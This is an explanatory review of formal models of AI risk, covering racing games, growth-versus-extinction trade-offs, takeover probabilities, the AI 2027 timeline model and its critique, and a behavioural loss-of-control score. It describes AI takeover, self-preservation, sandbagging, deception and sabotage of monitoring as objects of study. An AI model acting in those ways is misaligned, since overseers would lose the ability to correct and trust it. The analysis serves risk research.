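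The number µ sets how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team gains one point by dropping every precaution, so µ = 2 means that ability alone can put the ablest possible team two points ahead of the weakest. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose that µ = 2 and e = 1, and that five teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all begin with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/2 = 0.005. A win is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.004. But it was already going to win one time in five, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, so it loses 0.01/5 = 0.002. Because the gain is larger than the loss, every team lowers its safety level until it reaches 0.4, where the gain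 is also 0.002. The chance of disaster is then 60%. In general, the teams choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), with a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams.

With only two teams, each already wins half the time, so the same cut in safety loses a team 0.005. Even from complete safety, the cut gains a team no more than that, so both teams stay there and the chance of disaster is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With the same µ and e, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

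| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If the teams know everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins and gives up only enough safety to deter the second team from competing. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, so at full enmity (e = 1) a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk because they have little hope of winning otherwise. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether the race is close or whether it is behind, so it has less reason to take risks.

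Complete ignorance is always the safest case, but which of the other two is safer depends on the parameters. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if everyone knows everything. More teams usually mean more risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to gamble.

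Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. With five ignorant teams, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.4 reduces the risk from 60% to zero.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real companies and the model sets the link between safety level and disaster by definition. The model also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers don't know how to build a safe AI at any speed. If they are right, slowing the race helps only if somebody uses the time to find out how. The directions of the effects are more useful than their sizes, and researchers could test them, for instance by checking whether developers shorten their safety testing when a rival is about to release a model.

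### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, leaves out competition and asks what a well-meaning planner would do. He circulated the analysis as a working paper (Jones 2023), and American Economic Review: Insights, a leading economics journal, published it in 2024. The figures below are from the working paper.

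In his first model, using an advanced AI for T years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the chance of extinction per year of use. One more year of AI is worth the risk as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old at about $10 million. That is $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, about six times average annual consumption of $40,000, so v is about 6 today.

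Jones sets the growth rate g at 10%, several times the usual rate. If the annual extinction risk δ is 1% and v starts at 6, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, v rises, because each extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The planner stops when v reaches 10. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 12% at the outset and the planner never starts.

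How long it takes v to reach 10 depends on risk aversion, written γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With δ at 1%, Jones gets:

| Risk aversion γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so the planner accepts a one in three chance of killing everyone. At γ = 2, wellbeing cannot exceed 7 in Jones's units, and people today are at 6, so even unlimited wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth. Economists don't agree on the value of γ, though Jones considers values above 1 more sensible.

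Jones writes that his values for δ, 1% and 2%, are "completely made up". His second model doesn't need an assumed value for the risk. It treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment people adopt the AI, and calculates the largest risk that would be worth taking. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff is 4.9%.

For a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is only 7.1%, because utility cannot rise above 7. Someone whose utility would otherwise stay at 6 for ever should accept up to a 1 in 7 chance of death to reach 7. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the highest acceptable risk is half of 1 in 7.

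Longer lives raise the cutoff much more than wealth does. If the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the cutoff with 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life have no ceiling in this model, and they are in the same units as the years lost to extinction. In an even simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

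Many readers will find this repellent. Jones traces it to his assumption that a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as a tenth of the population dying. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the cutoffs.

A forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, extends the model to the choice of whether to pause AI. According to an August 2025 update to the post, the original code had found a local optimum, a choice better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The corrected results include some worthwhile pauses that the original code missed.

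### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will build the AI and asks how much people should spend on making it safer. They choose x, the spending, which brings the one-time risk down to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. N is the number of people and α measures how well the money works. In the main case δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. People have ten years before the risk arrives. They care only about their own lives, which they value at $10 million each.

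Jones finds that the best level of spending to reduce the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%. He also ran a Monte Carlo simulation with ten million draws, in which the risk, δ₀, ranged from 0 to 2% and the other uncertain inputs also varied widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the draws. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during COVID, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

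The March 2025 version of the paper appears to contain a serious mistake in its units. Spending 15.8% of average consumption, which Jones puts at $56,000, costs each person about $88,000 over ten years. According to the paper, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so the plan the paper calls optimal costs far more than it saves.

The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of only one of the ten years of spending. Counting all ten reduces the best amount in the main case to zero, because the first dollar of spending then buys about 42 cents' worth of reduced risk. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year.

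Jones calls 1% "a reasonable benchmark". He chose a figure below the medians of 5% and 10% in the survey by Grace and colleagues so that his conclusion wouldn't depend on an alarming estimate. But once the cost is counted properly, the argument that a selfish person should spend heavily against a 1% risk fails on these inputs. People who accept the surveyed researchers' figures, or who give some weight to future generations, still have a case for heavy spending.

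Nobody has data on how well the spending works either. If spending a year's GDP removed a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, Jones's answer would fall from 15.8% to 7.2%.

### Takeover without doom, and five ways it could go wrong

Unlike Jones, Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business include a separate step for losing control. Their paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), considers AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their model, a "takeover" is a sudden or gradual loss of control, after which AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.

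They think the best future also includes a takeover. An economy that had to wait for slow human decisions could not grow explosively, so the scenario they call cornucopia, with growth of 20–30% a year, requires people to give up control to an AI that looks after them. A takeover leads to doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, if the AI's goals are wrong from the start or if they go wrong later and nobody can correct them:

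p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The four probabilities are that such AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong, and that an AI with good goals is not open to correction. If each is 50%, AI with wrong goals contributes 12.5% and AI with good goals that is not open to correction contributes 6.25%, for a total of about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for these four numbers, so they chose values that roughly reproduce the total probabilities of doom given by well-known people. They warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. They represent Dario Amodei of Anthropic with a 30% chance of takeover and a fair chance of bad goals, which gives a 20% chance of doom. They represent Elon Musk with an 80% chance of takeover and a small chance of bad goals, which gives 15%. Two people could therefore give the same probability of doom but disagree widely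 about the probability of losing control.

They describe five ways in which a takeover could end badly:

1. The AI doesn't care about people and uses their resources for something else.
2. Its goals leave out something that people need. It might maximise some kinds of consumption and see no reason to provide breathable air, perhaps only once technology lets it separate the two.
3. Its goals include something lethal, such as a new drug that causes bliss.
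4. Growth has side effects that build up, such as pollution, dangerous weapons or a loss of purpose, and the AI doesn't correct for them.
5. The AI stops working after people have come to depend on it.

In the first case, people die at once. In the second and third, they may survive until a particular date, when some discovery makes the flaw fatal. In the fourth, the danger rises smoothly, and describing it requires a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it hasn't happened yet.

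### What a hazard rate does

Growiec and Prettner write the hazard of extinction at time t after the takeover as m(t). The probability that humanity is still alive at time t is

M(t) = exp(−∫m(s)ds)

with the integral running from 0 to t. The formula comes from splitting time into short steps and multiplying the chances of surviving each one. With a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving fifty separate years is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. If the hazard acts continuously instead of once a year, the integral is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.5), or 60.7%. The chance of extinction within fifty years is therefore about 39%. It is less than 50% because humanity can only go extinct once. If the 1% hazard never falls, extinction is certain in the end, after 100 years on average.

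Suppose the hazard also starts at 1% a year but decays at 5% a year, perhaps because people keep learning how to manage AI. Then m(t) = 0.01e^(−0.05t), and the integral over all future time is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Humanity survives forever with probability e^(−0.2), or 82%, so the chance of extinction is about 18%, nearly all of it in the first fifty years. If the hazard decays at 2.5% a year instead, the integral is 0.4 and the chance of extinction is 33%.

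All these futures start with the same hazard of 1%. Whether the long-run risk is 18%, 33% or 100% depends on what the modeller assumes about later years. The formula correctly converts a series of hazards into a chance of survival, but it doesn't determine what those hazards are.

Growiec and Prettner do connect the hazard to other quantities. For an economy that people still run, they cite a formula in which the hazard rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety:

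m = m̃ × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is consumption, H is spending on safety, and the other three symbols are numbers the modeller has to supply. As people get richer, they can afford more safety, so the risk may rise at first and fall later. An AI with fixed goals might never reduce the risk in this way. For this case, Growiec and Prettner use a milder formula, m(t) = ε log C(t), in which the hazard grows linearly when consumption grows exponentially.

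If consumption starts at 1, its lowest permitted value, and grows at 30% a year, setting ε at 0.001 produces an annual hazard of 0.3% after ten years and 1.5% after fifty. Humanity then survives for about 72 years on average, compared with about 177 years at 5% growth. Faster growth shortens survival in this example because the hazard is assumed to rise with consumption, and no observation supports setting ε at 0.001 rather than 0.01 or zero.

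The hazard is an input in all of these growth models. Jones gets a one in three chance of extinction by putting a constant hazard of 1% a year for forty years into the survival formula. His later paper starts with a 1% risk, and Growiec and Prettner either choose their hazards or solve for the highest one worth accepting. Armstrong and colleagues come a little closer to deriving a risk, since rivalry determines how much safety their teams choose. But they too assume how the level of safety affects the chance of disaster, much as climate economists choose a damage function that relates warming to economic losses.

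A growth model that assumes a given risk of extinction can show what else someone must assume to justify taking a 10% risk for the sake of growth, such as low risk aversion or much longer lives. It can't help determine whether the risk is 10% or 0.01%.

### Why the acceptable risk is so low

Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would accept a takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%, assuming risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% a year and growth that jumps from 1.75% to 30%. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would accept a takeover only if extinction were at least 196 years away. These limits are much stricter than Jones's. The planner would accept a 45% risk with risk aversion of 1, but only about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2.

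Most of the strictness comes from the choice of units. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the subsistence level, below which people die, and give life at that level a value of zero. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. They appear to have measured consumption in dollars per year and set subsistence at one dollar a year.

On this scale, with risk aversion of 1.5, people already have more than 99.5% of the greatest possible wellbeing, so a planner has almost nothing to gain from growth. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the highest risk the planner would accept would be about 16%, more than fifty times the published figure. Growiec and Prettner's tables vary risk aversion, growth and discounting but keep this scale fixed,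 although they describe their results as robust to a wide variety of parameter choices.

They also report that for a slowly increasing hazard the planner should "never" develop the AI. This can't be quite right, because in their model the planner always prefers the AI when the hazard is zero, so a small enough hazard must be acceptable. In the note under their table, they more carefully describe the acceptable values as extremely close to zero.

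Growiec and Prettner's estimates of how much people should give up are less sensitive to the choice of units, because they use risk aversion of 1. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever. That is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, since consumption growing at 30% a year would be back at its starting level within seven years. The estimate also assumes the risk is removed completely, and unlike Jones, Growiec and Prettner don't model whether any amount of research could do that.

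They argue that people should pay at least 10% of consumption even on the very low estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who dismisses the danger. But their calculation assumes that a takeover has already happened, after which the chance of doom is about 2%. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% includes the chance that no takeover happens, so the risk is some two hundred times smaller and the payment should be nearer 0.1%. That would still be tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide, and they cite an estimate that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Their conclusion that the world spends too little on safety is therefore better supported than their specific figures.

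### Seven desk rejections and a journal article

In a forum post from 3 November, *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, Growiec (2025) described trying to get this paper into a journal. Editors had rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. The journal *Futures*, which covers futures studies, replied that the topic was outside its scope. Another journal sent it to two referees, who were against it. One complained that the probabilities were "highly subjective" and lacked empirical support, and a referee also thought the assumption that a takeover could never be reversed was too absolute.

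The paper has since been accepted by Economic Modelling, a peer-reviewed journal. Growiec lists it on his university web page as a 2026 article, and a version from April 2026 includes thanks to two anonymous reviewers and an editor. Jones had already cited a manuscript dated January 2025, so the paper took more than a year to go from public draft to journal.

Growiec's experience counts against Cowen's suspicion that key figures in the debate avoid scrutiny, at least as a general explanation for the shortage of papers. He and Prettner repeatedly asked for scrutiny, and most of the editors declined to provide it. But Cowen had in mind some of the best-known people worried about AI, and the experience of two academic economists, who need journal articles for their careers, is little evidence of whether those people would submit their work for review.

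The post also doesn't establish that journals are biased against the subject. Editors reject many papers without review, and Growiec gives no comparison with papers of similar quality on other topics. He suspects that the idea of extinction scares editors away, which is possible but hard to check from rejection letters. But *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024), on the same subject, had appeared in a different journal, and Jones's paper came out in a prestigious one. A commenter under the post reported getting about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review, after many rejections.

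The referee's complaint about subjective probabilities was partly fair. Growiec answered that the main argument doesn't rely on any specific probability, since even a very small risk justifies more spending on safety. That answer holds for the calculation of how much risk a planner should accept. But the paper also concludes that humanity is exposed to too much risk today. This requires comparing the acceptable risk with the actual risk, and Growiec and Prettner's only estimates of the actual risk are the guesses of well-known people.

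The reviewers thanked in the April version seem to have missed the problem with the subsistence level, which affects the 0.28% figure far more than anything the earlier referees objected to. Growiec and Prettner made their replication files public in May 2026, so other economists can change the starting level of consumption and see how that affects the result.

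## The AI 2027 timeline model and the argument about peer review

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* and its model of AI progress on a website rather than in a journal on 3 April 2025, and almost a million people visited the site within a few weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and Scott Alexander helped with the writing. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI systems become better programmers than any human, speed up the research that produces their successors, and reach superintelligence during 2027. In one of its two endings, the companies race ahead and AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep AI under control, and power passes to a small group of technology executives and US officials.

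Eli Lifland, another author, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as one with so much detail could be. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", because the authors' median dates were later. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but a forecast that peaks in 2027 can have a median of 2028 or 2030 if it allows for long delays.

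The story came with research supplements, including a timeline model with public code. The model forecasts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. People lose control of AI in the story, but the timeline model doesn't include that event or estimate its probability. Carlsmith's chain of premises does give a probability of catastrophe, but it has no variable for the date.

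### How task length becomes a date

The simpler of the model's two methods starts from measurements by METR, which times skilled people on programming tasks and gives AI systems the same tasks. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people an hour. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months in 2024–25. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes, with a doubling time of about 4.5 months.

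They then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The program calculates when the horizon reaches that length, adds a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs.

If the doubling time T stays constant, growth is exponential. After t months, a horizon that started at H₀ is

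H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half takes ten doublings, or 45 months. But the forecasters also gave a 45% weight to "superexponential" growth, meaning growth faster than exponential. Of the many curves that fit that description, they picked one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

### A curve that reaches infinity on schedule

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the model that focused mainly on this curve. The critique was almost as long as the model's own documentation.

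Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. The next takes 5.4 months, the one after that 4.86, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

6 + 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.9² + … = 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months

Under the formula, which doesn't include the starting horizon, the AI can do tasks of any length after five years. This is true whether it begins with tasks that take an hour or a millionth of a second.

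| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Months if every doubling takes 6 | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 30 | 25 |
| 10 | 1.5 working months | 60 | 39 |
| 20 | 130 working years | 120 | 53 |
| 40 | 137 million working years | 240 | 59 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 60 |

With the model's initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, even without accounting for AI speeding up research. The formula gives no meaningful result for later dates. When titotal entered 2030, he got a negative number with an imaginary part.

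The curve also greatly reduces the effect of the forecasters' biggest disagreement. Lifland's threshold is eighty times as long as Jurkovic's. It would take 28 months longer to reach if every doubling took 4.5 months, but only about eight months longer if the doublings get shorter as the curve assumes. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date in the simulation was still the middle of 2026.

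Lifland and Kokotajlo have a reasonable answer to the nanosecond test. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which they and their colleagues published in December 2025, argues that the doubling time should depend on how capable the AI already is, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would then take about 16 years and the horizon would take more than 160 years to become infinite, which is much more sensible.

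But the reply doesn't justify the 10% rate of shrinkage. The time the model takes to reach infinity is the first doubling time divided by that rate. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, it takes 90 months at 5%, 45 months at 10% and 30 months at 15%. The original program used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, although the rate was one of the most influential numbers in the forecast and nobody had measured it.

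Two arguments support some curve of this kind. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by METR's definition, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must become infinite by a finite date. Lifland added that the skills needed for very long tasks, such as planning and noticing mistakes, carry over from one task to another, so going from one year to two may be easier than going from one hour to two. Titotal doubted this because an amateur can often finish a week-long job by following tutorials but a year-long job takes experience, and because AI systems have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

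Lifland's argument suggests that the curve steepens eventually, but it doesn't establish when. He later estimated how hard each doubling should be without looking at what his estimates implied for the model, and found that the chosen curve was too aggressive at short task lengths. The data don't determine when the curve steepens either. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite task length and the other only a few months. The forecasters agreed with that part of the critique.

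### A bug that showed up only in the past

The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research. In Lifland's version, research in early 2025 goes 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI, and 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders exist. Removing this speed-up from the more complicated method made Lifland's median four years later. The speed-up also makes even the "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially over time, which the documentation didn't make clear.

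Titotal tested this part of the model with a backcast, which means running it backwards in time. The backcast implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic improvement, which is only one part of that progress, by 3–30%. The multiplier for 2022 was about 0.6, which implies that AI tools were slowing research down at a time when most researchers didn't have any.

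The cause was a mistake in how the program filled in the values between 1.1 and 8.5. It took the geometric mean at the halfway point:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply this to the gain above 1 and then add the 1 back:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The two versions agree at the start and at the end, so checking those values would not reveal the error. Halfway through, however, research in the published program progressed more than 60% faster than Lifland intended. Correcting this alone moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder nine months later. The forecasters admit that they hadn't tried a backcast before publishing, and that they would have noticed the bug if they had. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits past time horizons fairly well, which they attribute largely to luck.

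The documentation for the more complicated method, "benchmarks and gaps", describes fitting a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, to predict when AI will match the best humans. But the program never uses the fitted date. Instead, each forecaster entered a date by judgement, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell well outside the range from the fit. Titotal at first accused the forecasters of leaving this input out of the documentation, then found it in a table and withdrew the accusation. The forecasters replied that the text described their adjustments, but they more or less agreed that the RE-Bench step was pointless and dropped it from later models.

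Finally, the graph that most people saw was a simplified illustration drawn by Lifland, not output from the model. Its caption stated that each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the program used 10%. The higher figure stood in for AI's help with research, and Lifland had run out of time to replace the graph. Alexander and Kokotajlo then plotted new AI systems against it and presented the match as mild support for their forecast. Months after the critique, the team found that the graph also showed a different curve from the one they had meant to draw, because the code shortened each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the horizon. They correctly point out that the erroneous curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's did, so comparing new systems with it had understated their case. But this was an accident, and readers could not have known which curve they were looking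 at.

### What the corrections did to the forecast

Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied to titotal in a comment. They conceded several mistakes and awarded a $500 bounty, but wrote that the critique did not significantly change their overall median. Lifland soon edited that sentence to say that it might. According to the full response in December, corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the team's own, moved the simpler method's median, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

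A shift of 27 months is large for a forecast that looked less than two and a half years ahead. Still, a 30% chance is substantial, and the forecasters had claimed only that 2027 was plausible. Lifland's own median had been 2030 all along, because he expected factors left out of the model to cause delays.

The two sides still disagree about what such a model is good for. Titotal objected to people basing life decisions on it. Lifland answered that people can't avoid making decisions that depend on AI's future, since someone who starts law school is already betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless. He also argued that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. This seems right as long as readers can see which parts are intuition. In April 2025 they mostly couldn't, and the team has since added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

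### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The forecasts have changed a lot since then, and the milestone has changed too. An "automated coder", an AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep, is a slightly less demanding milestone than a superhuman coder. A "superhuman AI researcher", which can replace a company's whole research staff, is a more demanding one.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
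|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The move in April 2026 came mainly from new measurements. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that time horizons were still growing at the faster recent rate. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, a judgement he made because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That cut removes more than one and a half doublings from the growth required.

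In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65% of the speed in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at $20 billion a year against $18 billion, while scores on a standard programming test were well behind. Time horizons had grown at almost exactly the pace of the model's central path (1.04 times) but about a third more slowly than the erroneous graph showed (0.66 times).

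By August 2026 the team put most weight on how much AI speeds up programmers, rather than on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs or how sharply the curve should bend. In the simple version of the newer method, the speedup factor minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo assumed that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that this quantity doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make programmers twenty times as fast. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

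This model is better because it has three inputs and can't grow to infinity, but the speed-up it starts from is still uncertain. A METR study put the speed-up at between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic employees put it at 4 times in a survey. With the other inputs unchanged, a starting speed-up of 1.2 gives 33 months and a starting speed-up of 4 gives 13.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than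 three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

If METR's central estimate is right, the revised model did badly, predicting slower progress than occurred. The original median of August 2027 now looks closer to the authors' own view than the corrected November 2029 does. That doesn't make the original reasoning sound, because a bug had moved the forecast earlier. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the revised model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

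The evidence behind this latest change is also harder to check than anything in the 2025 model. Anyone can rerun the forecasters' calculations, but the most important number now comes from documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would be much less surprising.

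None of these dates is a forecast of losing control. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. His warning is about the outcome Cowen wanted modelled, but it rests on his own judgement. The timeline models could at most supply a date for that outcome.

### Whether a journal would have done better

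Cowen linked to titotal's critique in a blog post, *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*, calling it excellent and taking the episode as a vindication of his long-standing call for "traditional peer review and formal modeling". He dismissed the first comment from Lifland and Kokotajlo as a "non-response". That was unfair, because they had admitted specific mistakes and paid titotal for finding them, though they badly underestimated how much the mistakes mattered.

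The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew the opposite lesson, arguing that this was peer review and that it had worked. A qualified outsider read the code, wrote to the authors, let Lifland check the critique for factual errors and published it, and the authors then fixed their model. He added that most public claims about the future of AI would fail much faster under the same scrutiny.

Dynomight (2025), another blogger, agreed in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, but declined to judge the technical dispute. Dynomight describes journal authors who write to hide their flaws, unpaid referees who skim the result, and readers who get no reply when they email about something odd. To Dynomight, an open argument between people who want to get the answer right seems better. A reader replied that machine learning already works much like this and is worse off for it, because the public critiques all go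 to famous papers, while formal review at least makes some expert read the obscure ones.

*AI 2027* supports the reader's point. Titotal was content to ignore the project until it had an audience of millions. Publishing the code wasn't enough to expose the errors. The blogger who wrote *The practical value of flawed models* had already run the program, found the superexponential curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero. But the blogger missed how odd the curve was, along with most of the other problems. Hundreds of people had commented on *AI 2027* before its release, and apparently none of them ran the timeline model backwards.

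However, Titotal's outside critique was clearly faster and more thorough than peer review would have been. It appeared about two months after the model, when a journal might still have been looking for referees. Referees probably would not have found the mistake in the research multiplier, because it was in the code, which they seldom read. Referees for other papers let through the contradictory gate in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, the slips in *AI Survival Stories* and the one-dollar subsistence level in Growiec and Prettner, all of which a reader could have found by hand.

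Even without reading the code, a competent referee would probably have asked for a range for the 10%, a comparison with past data, and the equations, which the documentation almost entirely lacked. The comparison would have exposed the bug before a million people saw the forecast. An editor could also have insisted that the public graph come from the model. Instead, the corrections reached far fewer people than the original forecast, and nobody independent ruled on which of titotal's objections the authors had answered.

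Modelers can get this kind of check without a journal. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each after the launch. If it had hired either of them a month earlier to look for errors in the model, it would probably have learned about the nine-month bug in time to fix it.

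## A behavioural score tested against simulated failures

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, try to measure something closer to loss of control than the dates in the AI 2027 forecasts. Their November preprint, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scores 13 AI models and tests whether those with higher scores misbehave more often in simulations.

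### How the score works

Huang and colleagues borrow an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct takes a motive, the ability to act on it, and weak control. They turn this into three factors, which they divide into 13 aspects:

- Misaligned motive (M) covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.
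- Harm-enabling capability (C) covers working without supervision, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Monitoring evasion (E) covers awareness of being watched, sandbagging (hiding an ability during a test), deception, persuasion, and sabotage of the monitoring.

The team measures these aspects with 29 tasks, each marked from 0 to 1, with higher marks meaning more risk. They average the tasks to get a figure for each aspect, then average the aspects to get the three factors. The loss-of-control score is M × C × E, so a model with factors of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would score 0.12. The actual scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

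Multiplying the factors works like an AND gate in a fault tree, since the score is zero if any factor is zero. Each factor is an average of test marks and would rise if a hard task were replaced with an easier one, so a score of 0.12 does not mean a 12% probability. Huang and colleagues describe the scores as still below a "substantial level" that might enable loss of control, but they have no data on where that level is.

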